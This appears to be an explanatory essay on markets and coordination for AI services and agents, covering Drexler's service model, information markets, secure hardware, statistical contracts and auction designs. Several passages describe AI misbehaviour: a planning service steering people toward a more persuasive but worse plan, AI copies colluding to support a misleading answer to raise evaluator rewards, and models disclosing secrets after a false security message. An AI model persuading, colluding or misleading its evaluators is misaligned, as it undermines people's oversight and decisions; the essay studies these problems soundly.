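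Gwern also argues that users want results more than advice. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and many would rather not drive at all. Keeping a person in the process can also make decisions slower or worse. If human checks take up half the time of each decision in high-speed trading, better software can at most double the speed. In chess contests that allowed computer help, players once added a good deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but Gwern reports that from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

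The argument about speed is weaker for the cancer trial. Suppose the trial takes 100 weeks, with 10 for analysis, 4 for human review and 86 for treating and observing patients. AI that made the analysis instant would cut the total to 90 weeks. Removing the human review as well would cut it to 86, a further saving of about 4%. Few hospitals would drop an ethics review to save four weeks, even if the law let them.

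Others argue that tools may turn into agents without anyone deciding that they should. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, argues that if a user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal, that plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is one of the user's most capable resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that AI companies want agents because their customers do.

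These arguments are stronger against tools than against Drexler's services, which can include agents that act. For example, a recruitment agent could contact patients and book appointments for six weeks on a fixed budget, then stop. The pressure Gwern describes might still loosen these limits. A hospital would save its staff some work by letting the agent extend its own deadline and budget, and enough such changes would remove most of the original limits.

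### Objections to the service model, and the replies

AI researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of many of CAIS's conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the trial, a coordinator that could handle any unexpected problem would need to understand medicine, law and hospital management, so it might effectively be a general agent.

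Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, wrote a widely read summary of CAIS and answered many of Ngo's points, although Shah also thought that unified agents seemed to work better. Shah replied that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, and that understanding the world broadly is different from pursuing a long-term goal in it. Ngo had anticipated this reply, and thought the real disagreement was over how well such a system would compete. Experiments comparing performance could answer that question for particular tasks.

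Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what human control would involve. Shah expected people to keep making the important decisions while AI did most of the thinking, much as a driver follows a navigation app but checks that the road is open. Ngo compared this to a company board that can dismiss the chief executive but does not run the company. In the hospitals' case, a committee that chooses among three plans and can see why the others failed would have more control than one that can only stop a plan already under way.

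Ngo and Shah disagree partly about which precedent to learn from. Ngo noted that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals with open-ended goals. Shah preferred to look at earlier technologies, which developed mostly through people improving and combining parts. Ngo answered that no earlier technology, whether as one system or as many, could do every human task. Ngo expected services to spread through industry but never become comprehensive, and expected research on general agents to eventually overtake them.

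Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that dividing AI into services either loses what makes intelligence powerful or leaves one service with enough general intelligence to be dangerous. Drexler replied that CAIS places no limit on how intelligent a service may be and is a way to build general intelligence, not a substitute for it. He also argued that collusion would be difficult among separate systems with different roles and information. Language models have given both sides some support, since a single model became broadly capable sooner than Drexler had expected, but developers can still assign it narrow roles.

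### Who coordinates the work

Each model needs some way to divide up the work and settle on a plan, and only Gaia makes prices central to it.

| Model | What divides up the work | Who chooses the plan | Role of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Services that coordinate other services | People, from a list of options | Optional |
| Drexler's open agency | An organisation that sets roles, budgets and deadlines | People, with help from critics | Optional |
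| davidad's architecture | A central policy that hands out short tasks | Stakeholders, after a program proposes a compromise | None specified |
| Gaia Network | Nodes that query and credit one another | The owner of each node | Central, once nodes can trade credits |
| General agent | The model itself | The model, within whatever limits its principal sets | None inside the agent |

The hospitals could therefore use the same services with or without a market. If they owned the services, they could have an orchestrator assign the work without any payment. They could rent the services from one firm for a yearly fee, which involves a price but no bidding. Or they could announce each task and let competing suppliers make offers. Drexler's case for bounded services concerns how to divide and check work, and it applies to all three arrangements.

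A general agent would still need a market. It could do much of the skilled work that buyers would otherwise pay for, such as running a statistical analysis or drafting a contract. But it could not work out from its training what happened to patients whose records a hospital keeps private, so it would have to buy that information or ask for it. General agents would therefore probably reduce trade in inference and finished services more than trade in private data.

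Selling advice on a market can also make the advice worse. Suppose a planning service can recommend a careful plan worth 10 to the hospitals, which they would accept with probability 0.5, or a more appealing plan worth 8, which they would accept with probability 0.9. A service that maximises its expected effect on the world would recommend the appealing plan, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Drexler proposes to score each plan by its value if the hospitals adopt it. The careful plan then scores higher, 10 to 8, and the service has no incentive to persuade. But he warns that the incentive returns if developers compete and measure success by demand. Hospitals that own their planning service can insist on Drexler's scoring rule, but a seller who is paid for each accepted plan has a reason to recommend the appealing one.

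## Can a buyer judge information before paying for it?

If a hospital could judge both plans before paying, it could resist a seller who recommends the appealing plan over the better one. The obstacle is the inspection paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in the 1960s. Sellers hide their information until someone buys it because they expect that a buyer who has already read it will not pay. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) notes that sellers on real data marketplaces often offer a single free sample as a preview.

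### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Suppose a mining company is looking for copper, and its agent can buy reports on five sites from five surveyors. (Figures about this company are invented unless a source is named.) The reports are worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 to the company. Each surveyor needs 80% of its report's value to cover its costs. The surveyors know how good their reports are, but the agent cannot tell the reports apart, so it offers each surveyor the average value of the reports on sale.

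| Offer per report | Reports that surveyors will sell at this price | Average value of those reports |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $20,000, $40,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Each time the agent lowers its offer to the new average, the best remaining surveyor leaves. The company ends up with only the worst report, although both sides could have gained from trading any of the five. George Akerlof described this process in 1970 for used cars, and *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies it to information. AI traders do not automatically avoid it. In simulations reported in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), one-off markets with hidden quality largely broke down unless sellers were liable for poor service.

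The law offers only partial protection. A company that signs a non-disclosure agreement could still use what it reads, and the surveyor would have to notice this and prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 1,600 start-ups which found that many deals with investors never formed, possibly because founders feared the investors would copy their inventions.

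### The Information Bazaar

People cannot choose to forget a report they have read, but software can delete it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, around this difference. It works as follows:

1. A person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts a request on a bulletin board.
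2. Seller agents search their documents and reply with offers. Each offer contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how well it matches the question.
3. The buyer agent removes duplicates and takes the 50 offers with the best scores. A ranking model cuts these to three, and a language model reads the three passages and decides which to buy.
4. The agent pays for the passages it accepts and erases the rest from its memory.
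5. The agent may use what it has bought to ask follow-up questions, which go through the same steps. It then writes an answer using only the passages it has paid for.

Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. They had the model Llama 2 write questions that individual passages could answer and kept the best 110, so they knew of at least one right passage for each question. They based prices on the citation count of each paper's first author.

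One experiment measured the effect of inspection by offering three language models the right passage and two other relevant ones. In one version the models could read the passages, and in the other they saw only the titles of the papers and sections. The table shows, in percentage points, how reading the text changed what the models bought.

| Purchase | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
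| Only the right passage | +18.3 | +17.2 | +4.8 |
| The right passage and others | −13.1 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Only other passages | −6.7 | −14.8 | −3.5 |
| Nothing | +3.6 | −6.9 | −6.7 |

GPT-4 mostly switched from wrong passages to the right one. Llama 2 had often bought the right passage already, along with others it didn't need, and inspection mainly stopped it from buying the extras. How often each model bought the right passage, with or without others, changed by about 5 points for Llama 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5 (the sum of the first two rows).

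Rahaman and colleagues then ran the whole market with Llama 2 as the buyer and used GPT-4 to compare the quality of the answers. For the same spending, the buyer gave better answers when it could read passages before paying for them, especially when it spent more. Without that preview, quality levelled off after about 50 credits of spending. Two people checked a sample of 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

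The buyers also made mistakes that inspection did not prevent. When the market offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-4 and Llama 2 never bought both. GPT-3.5 avoided buying both only when its prompt told it to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one version cost more than the other, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors. The order of the offers affected what all three models bought.

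Current models are far more capable, so these error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The market's design is a greater limitation. Sellers could not change their prices or rewrite passages to make them more attractive, and the right passage was always for sale. Sellers in a real market would have more freedom. For example, *Toolflation* (2026) examines a market in which buyer agents see only sellers' descriptions of their tools, and sellers distort those descriptions. Letting buyers read the goods removes that problem, but sellers can still choose what to leave out.

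### Corrections that sellers leave out

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a buyer can read exactly what it is buying and still misjudge it. The paper's example gives only probabilities, so here they are applied to the mining company. The company thinks a site has a 10% chance of holding enough copper to mine. A surveyor has a rock sample rich in copper, which alone would raise the company's estimate to 40%. But the surveyor also knows that the sample came from the only visible vein on the site, and the two facts together put the probability at 20%.

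The company gives a probability for copper, and its payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. This is known as log scoring, and it makes an honest probability the best answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh value a piece of information, once the buyer has read it, as

value = expected payoff of the new choice − expected payoff of the old choice

They calculate both terms with the buyer's new beliefs and then subtract the price. Before the price, the two possible offers are worth:

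sample alone = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31 nats

sample and its origin = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04 nats

The surveyor can charge about seven times as much by hiding where the sample came from. If the company knew both facts, it would value the sample alone at −0.05 nats, because a forecast of 40% does worse than the original 10% when the right answer is 20%.

Under the probabilities that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use, a third of rich samples come with the bad news. The chance of copper is 50% without the bad news and 20% with it, so a buyer who has seen only the sample correctly estimates the chance at 40%. But the buyer cannot tell which kind of sample it has, and the surveyor has no reason to help.

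### Recursive inspection

Before paying, the agent could go back to the market and ask for information about the sample. A rival surveyor might know where the sample came from, and could sell that fact because it is worth 0.09 nats to a buyer about to assign a probability of 40%.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh first consider repeating the Bazaar's procedure, with the agent using information from the second round only to decide what to buy in the first. Their example of how this can fail is a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. In the first round, sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. In the second, someone offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins.

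If the agent forgets the fact about boiling before it chooses a meal, the best it can do is buy the warning about legumes and eat rice. This would happen even if all the information were free. The fact about boiling is useful for choosing both what to read and what to eat, but the procedure discards it after the first use.

Their recursive inspection protocol keeps such facts. For the mining company, it would work like this:

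1. The company posts its question about the site, and surveyors make offers that only an AI buyer can read.
2. Before choosing, the AI buyer posts a new question about which offers to buy. Sellers respond with information about those offers, such as the origin of a sample.
3. A second AI buyer handles these new offers and can consult the market in turn, down to a fixed depth.
4. The buyers make their choices in reverse order, starting with the deepest. Each purchase goes to all the later decisions, and the buyers forget everything they did not purchase.
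5. The company makes its forecast using everything that the AI buyers purchased.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this protocol gives an agent an expected payoff, after paying for information, at least as high as under any other "admissible" protocol. The expectation is taken before the agent knows what sellers will offer. In an admissible protocol, a decision cannot use the offers made to inform it unless the agent buys them, so the agent cannot read everything and pay for nothing.

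An agent can still regret its purchases, because in hindsight it would always have been cheaper to make the same final choice without buying the information that led to it. The proof assumes that the agent calculates probabilities perfectly. It also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it does not show that sellers would offer corrections. If only the original surveyor knows about the vein, a second round reveals nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol, which they suggest using for product inspections and fact-checking, but they do not report how well AI buyers trade on it.

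### Using the same idea to judge AI outputs

People who train an AI system by rating its answers face the same problem as the mining company. The system may know more than they do, and a misleading answer can earn a higher rating than a complete one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose having copies of the same AI model take turns adding information until the next copy expects no gain from adding more. The human evaluator then uses everything the copies have revealed to score each contribution by how much it improved the evaluator's decision.

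The table applies this rule to the copper example, treating information as free to provide.

| What the copies reveal | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The first gives the sample, and the second gives its origin | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The first gives both facts, and the second adds nothing | 0.04 | 0 |

The first copy now does better by revealing the origin itself, because otherwise the second copy would reveal it and leave the first with a negative reward. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a fixed number of copies could agree to support a misleading answer and share a higher total reward. Without a limit, a further copy could profit by exposing them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first copy gives an answer that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent.

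That answer may not be the best one the model could give. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, an evaluator initially prefers option A, but option B is better by 1 unit. A cheap argument shows that B is better, but another cheap argument seems to refute it, and rebutting that one costs 100 units. The first copy expects the refutation and cannot afford the rebuttal, so it never makes the correct argument and the evaluator chooses A. They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not yet done so. That limit would be a weak guarantee when true claims are expensive to defend.

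### Who guarantees the forgetting

Both the Bazaar and recursive inspection require the AI buyer to forget what it doesn't buy. In the Bazaar, the marketplace enforces this by controlling the buyer agents. A language model keeps no memory of a conversation once the program running it deletes the text, but whoever operates the computer could save a copy first, so sellers would have to trust the operator.

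Stephenson and colleagues propose using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. The seller's agent reveals an invention to the buyer's agent inside this environment, and the two bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session.

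Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, but the inventor could make only $400,000 from it without the buyer. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, an inventor without protection reveals nothing and keeps $400,000, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the secure hardware, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the buyer $300,000. An AI buyer might overpay by mistake, so its principal would also set a spending limit.

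Such hardware is not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that have extracted secrets by measuring a processor's timing or its patterns of memory access. A valuable secret gives the companies that run the hardware a reason to attempt something similar. Stephenson and colleagues would therefore split the secret among several companies, so that k of them would have to conspire to read it. They estimate the highest value that this arrangement can protect as

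safe value = k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance of detecting each company's breach, and C is the penalty. If p is 0.5 and C is $1 million, one company can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. If a thief needs three companies, the limit rises to $21 million. This calculation assumes the detections are independent, which might not be true if all three companies use the same chip with the same flaw.

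The buyer's decision can also reveal the secret. Suppose the surveyor is selling only a yes or no on whether the site has copper. The company could tell its agent to buy the answer if it is yes and refuse it if it is no. Even if the agent then forgot everything, the company would learn from a refusal that the site has no copper, and would get that answer for free. A decision to buy or refuse reveals little about a long technical report, so forgetting protects long documents better than short answers. Sellers of short answers would need some control over the buyer agent's instructions.

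Even if the protection works, AI agents have to recognise it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model represented an inventor and answered a potential buyer's question. Each was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in total. A separate model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 to 1.

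| What the seller's agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not secure | 0.30 |
| It was secure, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| It was secure, and a check confirmed this | 0.47 |
| It was secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's hardly changed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less than with no check. In an earlier experiment by the same group, AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in secret and delete the talks afterwards.

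In the main experiment, the models were not in secure hardware and the checks were simulated. Bottazzi and Park treat greater disclosure as a sign that a model understood it was safe, but the models that disclosed more were trusting a false message. A dishonest buyer could send the same message. It would be safer for ordinary software to verify the hardware before the agent receives any secrets, so that the language model never has to judge whether it is safe to disclose them.

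### Checking encrypted information

Cryptography can remove the need to forget, because the buyer gets a score for the information without ever seeing it. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, propose a protocol of this kind. It has three phases:

1. **Ranking.** Each seller encrypts a document in a way that lets the buyer's agent do calculations on it without reading it. The agent calculates a relevance score and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the document. The buyer and seller must work together to decrypt these two results, and the seller first checks that they reveal nothing else.
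2. **Verification.** The chosen seller encrypts the document again with a new key and sends it to the buyer. The seller also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the key will unlock the document with the right fingerprint but does not reveal the key.
3. **Payment.** The buyer locks the money in a program on a blockchain. The seller can collect it only by publishing the key, which the buyer then uses to read the document. If the seller does nothing before a deadline, the buyer gets a refund.

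A seller therefore cannot swap the document after the buyer has scored it, and a buyer cannot read it without paying. Yao and colleagues assume that the parties do not collude and that the cryptography and the blockchain work as designed. They do not need to assume that a marketplace operator or chip maker is honest.

The protocol is still far too slow for ordinary documents. Yao and colleagues tested the ranking phase on random inputs of 2 to 32 bytes. Calculating the encrypted fingerprint took 87 seconds for 32 bytes, which is about five words of English. The time grew roughly in proportion to length, so a 2,000-byte page would take about an hour and a half. Scoring took 0.04 seconds, but it used a simple comparison between lists of numbers, and a more capable language model would take much longer to run on encrypted text. The payment steps took 11 to 17 seconds each on a test blockchain.

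Related methods estimate how useful a whole dataset would be for training a model. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani, 2025) speeds this up by scoring a small representative part of the dataset. The method took less than 15 minutes, excluding preparation, for models with millions of parameters, though leading language models are far larger. *SecDVA* (2026) estimates how much a dataset would improve a buyer's model on the buyer's own test questions, while keeping both the questions and the seller's data hidden. The estimate's usefulness depends on the quality of those questions, and a buyer entering a new field may not know what to ask.

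A simple relevance score also doesn't measure whether a document is true. A false report about copper could match the mining company's question perfectly. Judging the report's plausibility takes a capable model, so *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* proposes using AI models where cryptography can't handle the task. Such a model would read both sides' secrets, have strict limits on its output, and keep no memory afterwards. This again leaves open who would guarantee that the model retains nothing.

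### Contracts that make sellers bet on quality

A buyer who cannot judge quality could instead offer terms that only a good seller would accept. Miller and Drexler had suggested that newcomers post a bond and lose it if they perform badly. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calls such arrangements statistical contracts and works out what the payments must be to deter bad sellers.

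Their main example is a drug company that knows whether its drug works, while the regulator does not. A trial costs the company $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. The company's expected profit depends on what approval is worth:

| Profit if approved, before the trial's cost | Expected profit, ineffective drug | Expected profit, effective drug |
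|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$5 million | $70 million |
| $200 million | 0 | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $40 million | $790 million |

With $1 billion at stake, a company can expect to profit from testing drugs it knows are useless. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and companies tested them all, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this a basic weakness of ordinary testing, which does nothing to discourage a company that knows its drug is a placebo.

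A company breaks even on ineffective drugs when the prize is 20 times the cost of entry, because one in 20 of them passes the test. A regulator could cap the company's profit at that level or make the test stricter. If only 0.5% of ineffective drugs passed, the prize could be 200 times the cost before they became profitable.

Bates and colleagues generalise this rule to payments that vary with the strength of the evidence. An e-value is a number calculated from test results that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. In the drug example with a $200 million prize, the e-value is 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its average for a bad drug is 0.05 × 20 = 1. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract leaves sellers of bad products with no expected profit if, and only if, every possible payment divided by the cost of entry is an e-value. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent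 Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) expresses this as

expected profit = cost × (expected e-value − 1)

The mining company could use such a contract to buy a prediction model without inspecting it. Suppose a surveyor says its model can tell which of two sites has more copper. The surveyor stakes $1,000, and the model makes predictions for ten pairs of sites. The company multiplies the stake by 1.6 for each correct prediction and by 0.4 for each wrong one. Someone who guesses is right half the time, and 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so a guesser's stake stays at $1,000 on average.

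| Correct predictions out of ten | Payment to the surveyor |
|---|---|
| 5 | $107 |
| 8 | $6,872 |
| 10 | $109,951 |

A surveyor who guesses gets back $1,000 on average, but usually much less. One whose model is right 80% of the time gets back about $21,600 on average. A surveyor cannot expect to profit by guessing and stopping after a lucky streak, because, as Jordan explains, bets of this kind remain e-values whenever the test ends. Bad sellers cannot expect to gain by entering under many names either, since every entry has an expected profit of zero or less. By contrast, the owner of a dataset can sometimes collect a larger Shapley payment by submitting copies of it.

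The company does not need to know what share of surveyors are dishonest, but it needs enough money to pay the winners. A drug regulator, by contrast, can let the market pay and only has to limit the profit. The company must also be sure that the surveyor gains nothing else from taking part, such as publicity that brings in other customers. Bates and colleagues show that when sellers dislike risk, the contract still deters the bad ones, but some good ones may stay away too. For example, a small surveyor with an excellent model might not be able to risk the entry fee.

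Some researchers have proposed that buyers pay part of the cost of testing. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) discusses one such design and itself studies sellers who decide whether to keep testing as results come in.

Statistical contracts also require results that both sides can observe within a reasonable time. They suit a model whose many predictions the company can soon check by drilling. They are much less practical for a single report on copper demand in 2050, because the surveyor would have to wait more than two decades to be paid.

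## Can auctions price inference and assign it to the right model?

A seller can bet on quality only if both sides will soon see the results. Many purchases of inference meet this condition, because ordinary software can often check a model's answer. Suppose a software company has thousands of small bugs to fix, and automated tests show within seconds whether a fix works. Several providers sell models that could write the fixes, at different costs and with different success rates. The company could make them compete for each bug in an auction. (Figures about this company are invented.)

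### Why honest bids pay in a reverse auction

In a reverse auction, sellers bid and the lowest bid wins. In the second-price version, the winner receives the lowest losing bid instead of its own. Drexler and Miller's auction of processor time used the same idea, but with buyers bidding. Here the company accepts only providers whose fixes pass the tests at least 80% of the time.

| Provider | Cost per query | Fixes that pass | Outcome |
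|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cents | 60% | Not eligible |
| B | 3 cents | 90% | Wins and receives 5 cents |
| C | 5 cents | 95% | Loses |

B's bid determines whether B wins, but not how much it receives. If B bid 4 cents, it would still win and receive 5. If it bid 6, it would lose to C and give up a profit of 2 cents. Bidding below cost doesn't help either. If C had bid 2.5 cents, B could win by bidding 2, but would receive only 2.5 cents for work that costs it 3. B therefore does best by bidding its true cost, whatever C bids. Without the quality threshold, A would win and receive 3 cents, so the company pays 2 cents more per query for the higher pass rate.

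Most providers charge a fixed price per token instead. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example in which two equally good providers charge 6 and 7 cents a token but have costs of only 1 and 4 cents. A buyer pays 6 cents, while competition could push the price down to 4. But an auction can cost the buyer more when the winner has no close rival, because the price depends on the runner-up's cost. If B charged its costs plus 25%, the software company would pay 3.75 cents, less than the 5 cents it pays in the auction.

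### Learning costs and quality from experience

In the example, the company knows every pass rate and the providers know their costs. A real provider may not know how many tokens a new kind of task will take. Rontogiannis and colleagues designed a platform on which both sides learn as they go:

1. Each provider answers one query at a fixed maximum price.
2. Before each later query, every provider submits a bid.
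3. The platform keeps an average score for each provider's answers and adds a margin for error, which shrinks as the provider answers more queries. It sets aside any provider whose average plus margin is below the buyer's threshold.
4. The platform subtracts a larger discount from the bids of less-tested providers, and the lowest adjusted bid wins. The winner receives the highest bid with which it would still have won.
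5. Now and then the platform picks a little-tested provider regardless of its bid and pays it the maximum price.

Suppose B bids 3 cents with a discount of 0.5, and C bids 5 cents with a discount of 1. Their adjusted bids are 2.5 and 4 cents. B wins and is paid 4.5 cents, the most it could have bid without losing.

Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider that does not know its rivals or how many queries will come maximizes the profit it can guarantee itself by bidding its current estimate of its average cost. If all providers bid this way, the share of queries that go to anyone but the cheapest qualified provider very probably shrinks towards zero. The average payment approaches the cost of the second-cheapest qualified provider.

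Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform on two sets of questions with known answers, using simulated providers that each served one small open model. Each test ran for 70,000 queries. They had no data on providers' costs, so they estimated them by dividing public list prices by 1.25. The table leaves out the exploratory queries at the maximum price and gives prices near the end of each test.

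| | School maths | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 4 |
| Qualified providers | 3 | 2 |
| Price compared with the winner's cost | 71% higher | 10% higher |
| Price compared with the winner's list price | 37% higher | 12% lower |
| Queries before the best provider led | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The buyer saved money in science, where the runner-up's costs were close to the winner's. In maths, the winner was much cheaper to run than its nearest qualified rival and kept most of the difference. Prices were still rising when the test ended and would eventually settle about 71% above the list price in maths and 6% below it in science.

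The science test was slow partly because one unqualified model fell only 3.7 percentage points short of the threshold. The platform's formula gives a margin for error of about 28 points after a provider has answered 100 queries, and reducing it to 3.7 takes about 9,000 queries. A buyer with a few hundred queries would therefore pay for much of the learning but get little benefit from it. The platform also needs reliable scores and at least two qualified providers. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that bidders might collude. The platform suits the software company, which has many similar bugs and automatic tests, much better than someone buying a single piece of legal advice.

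### Selling a task from one agent to the next

Fixing a harder bug may take several steps. One agent might find the faulty code, another write the fix, and a third test and submit it. In a chain of auctions, each agent buys the task from the agent before it, does its step and sells the result to the next. In this example, the company pays $10 to whoever submits a working fix, and the three steps cost $1, $2 and $1.

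Suppose several identical agents compete for each step. The last one spends $1 and collects $10. If it bid $8 for the task, it would make a profit of $1, so a rival could bid $8.50 and still gain. Bids stop rising at $9, when there is no profit left. The agent that writes the fix can therefore sell it for $9, and the same competition pushes its own bid up to $7. In general,

bid = expected price from the next agent − own cost

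| Step | Cost | Sells for | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty code | $1 | $7 | $6 |
| Write the fix | $2 | $9 | $7 |
| Test and submit | $1 | $10 (the reward) | $9 |

Each bid equals the final reward minus the remaining costs, which is the expected value of finishing the task from that point. If the company sells the task to the first agent for $6 and pays $10 at the end, its net cost is $4, the same as the cost of the work.

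The chain can also select the better way to do a step. Suppose the ordinary agent's fixes work only 80% of the time, so the last agent expects $8 from them and bids $7. A more careful agent spends $3 instead of $2, and its fixes always work. It can sell them for $9 and bid $6, while the ordinary agent sells for $7 and bids $5. The careful agent wins without anyone comparing the two plans as a whole, because credit is assigned through resale prices. But the last agent must be able to recognise the better fix before buying it, which brings back the inspection paradox.

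### From the Hayek machine to markets with several goods

These chains come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces them to John Holland's "bucket brigade", a system whose rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the rules set their own bids and stopped the system from creating or destroying credit. Eric Baum then enforced property rights more strictly in his Hayek machine. Its agents trade a single good, the right to act and collect the reward, and the highest bidder pays the previous owner.

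In all these systems, an agent has to buy the whole state of the world. A translator bidding on a software release would have to value the code and artwork as well as the manual. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide" market that divides the world into separate goods, so that the translator buys only the manual and other agents can work at the same time. An agent can work out what to pay for its inputs from the prices of its outputs. For example, if one page of source text yields two translated pages that sell for $3 each, an extra source page is worth up to $6 minus the cost of translation. Repeating this calculation back through the market resembles backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks.

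Dividing the world into goods makes prices harder to find. A buyer may want the translated manual only if the code is ready too, and separate auctions handle such combinations badly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some algorithm can find prices at which supply equals demand for every good, though they note that this calculation is often intractable. They present the design as an idea for future work and report no experiments.

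### When competition is imperfect

In 2020 Chang and colleagues proved that a chain of second-price auctions can lead selfish agents to the best overall plan, but their proof relied on exact copies of every agent. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, objects that exact copies would compete away all profit, leaving agents no reason to join and owners no reason to copy their agents.

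Real agents would therefore bid less than a task is worth to them. The table shows what happens in the bug-fixing chain if every agent bids the same fraction of its value.

| Bid as a share of value | Last agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.00 | $7.00 | $6.00 |
| 90% | $8.10 | $5.49 | $4.04 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $1.25 | $0.13 |
| 40% | $3.60 | $0.64 | None |

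At 40%, the first agent would spend $1 to produce something that sells for 64 cents, so it refuses and nobody fixes the bug. The task is still worth doing, but the agents at the end of the chain keep too much of the reward. An agent with no rivals would bid almost nothing.

The Google DeepMind team saw this collapse in a simulated network of translators. With only one agent per step, payments stopped reaching the earlier agents, which went bankrupt one after another. With two slightly different agents per step, the market worked for two of the four bidding methods tested, and with four agents it worked for all of them. Second-price auctions needed subsidies to keep the chain going, because the winner paid the second-highest bid while the previous agent received the highest. The team therefore preferred auctions in which the winner pays its own bid and each agent learns how far below its own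 valuation to bid.

Another experiment tested the market on research questions. Eight agents searched four separate collections of documents, such as medical journals and social media, and a ninth wrote the answer. All nine used the same small model. The costs include running a central model that rated each agent's relevance.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One small model working alone | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
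| Market of small-model agents | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| One large model working alone | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market got most of the large model's accuracy for about a tenth of the cost. But when the agents learned to bid by another standard method, the success rate was only 40.0%. In a second test, on questions that required facts from two documents, the market scored 85.0% and the small model alone scored 84.8%. The market cost eight times as much as the small model, and nearly all of that was for the central model, so a central planner still did much of the judging in this decentralised design.

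A third test, on competition maths, compared the market more closely with an orchestrator. Agents bid to write, check or improve a solution, and another agent bid to submit it as it was. Work continued only if some agent valued another round more than submitting the current answer. The market solved 74.8% of problems, compared with 72.6% for an orchestrator that did a similar amount of work. However, training may explain some of the difference, because the market's agents had trained on similar problems to estimate values, while the orchestrator followed written instructions.

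### Bidding with plans instead of prices

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask agents to bid with a short plan for the task. They tested four Qwen3 models, priced from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens, on 753 search and coding tasks that took human experts from a few seconds to an hour each. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model did about 90% as well as the largest, but on the hardest its success rate was only about a fifth of the largest model's. A buyer that could tell which tasks were easy could therefore save money by using small models for them.

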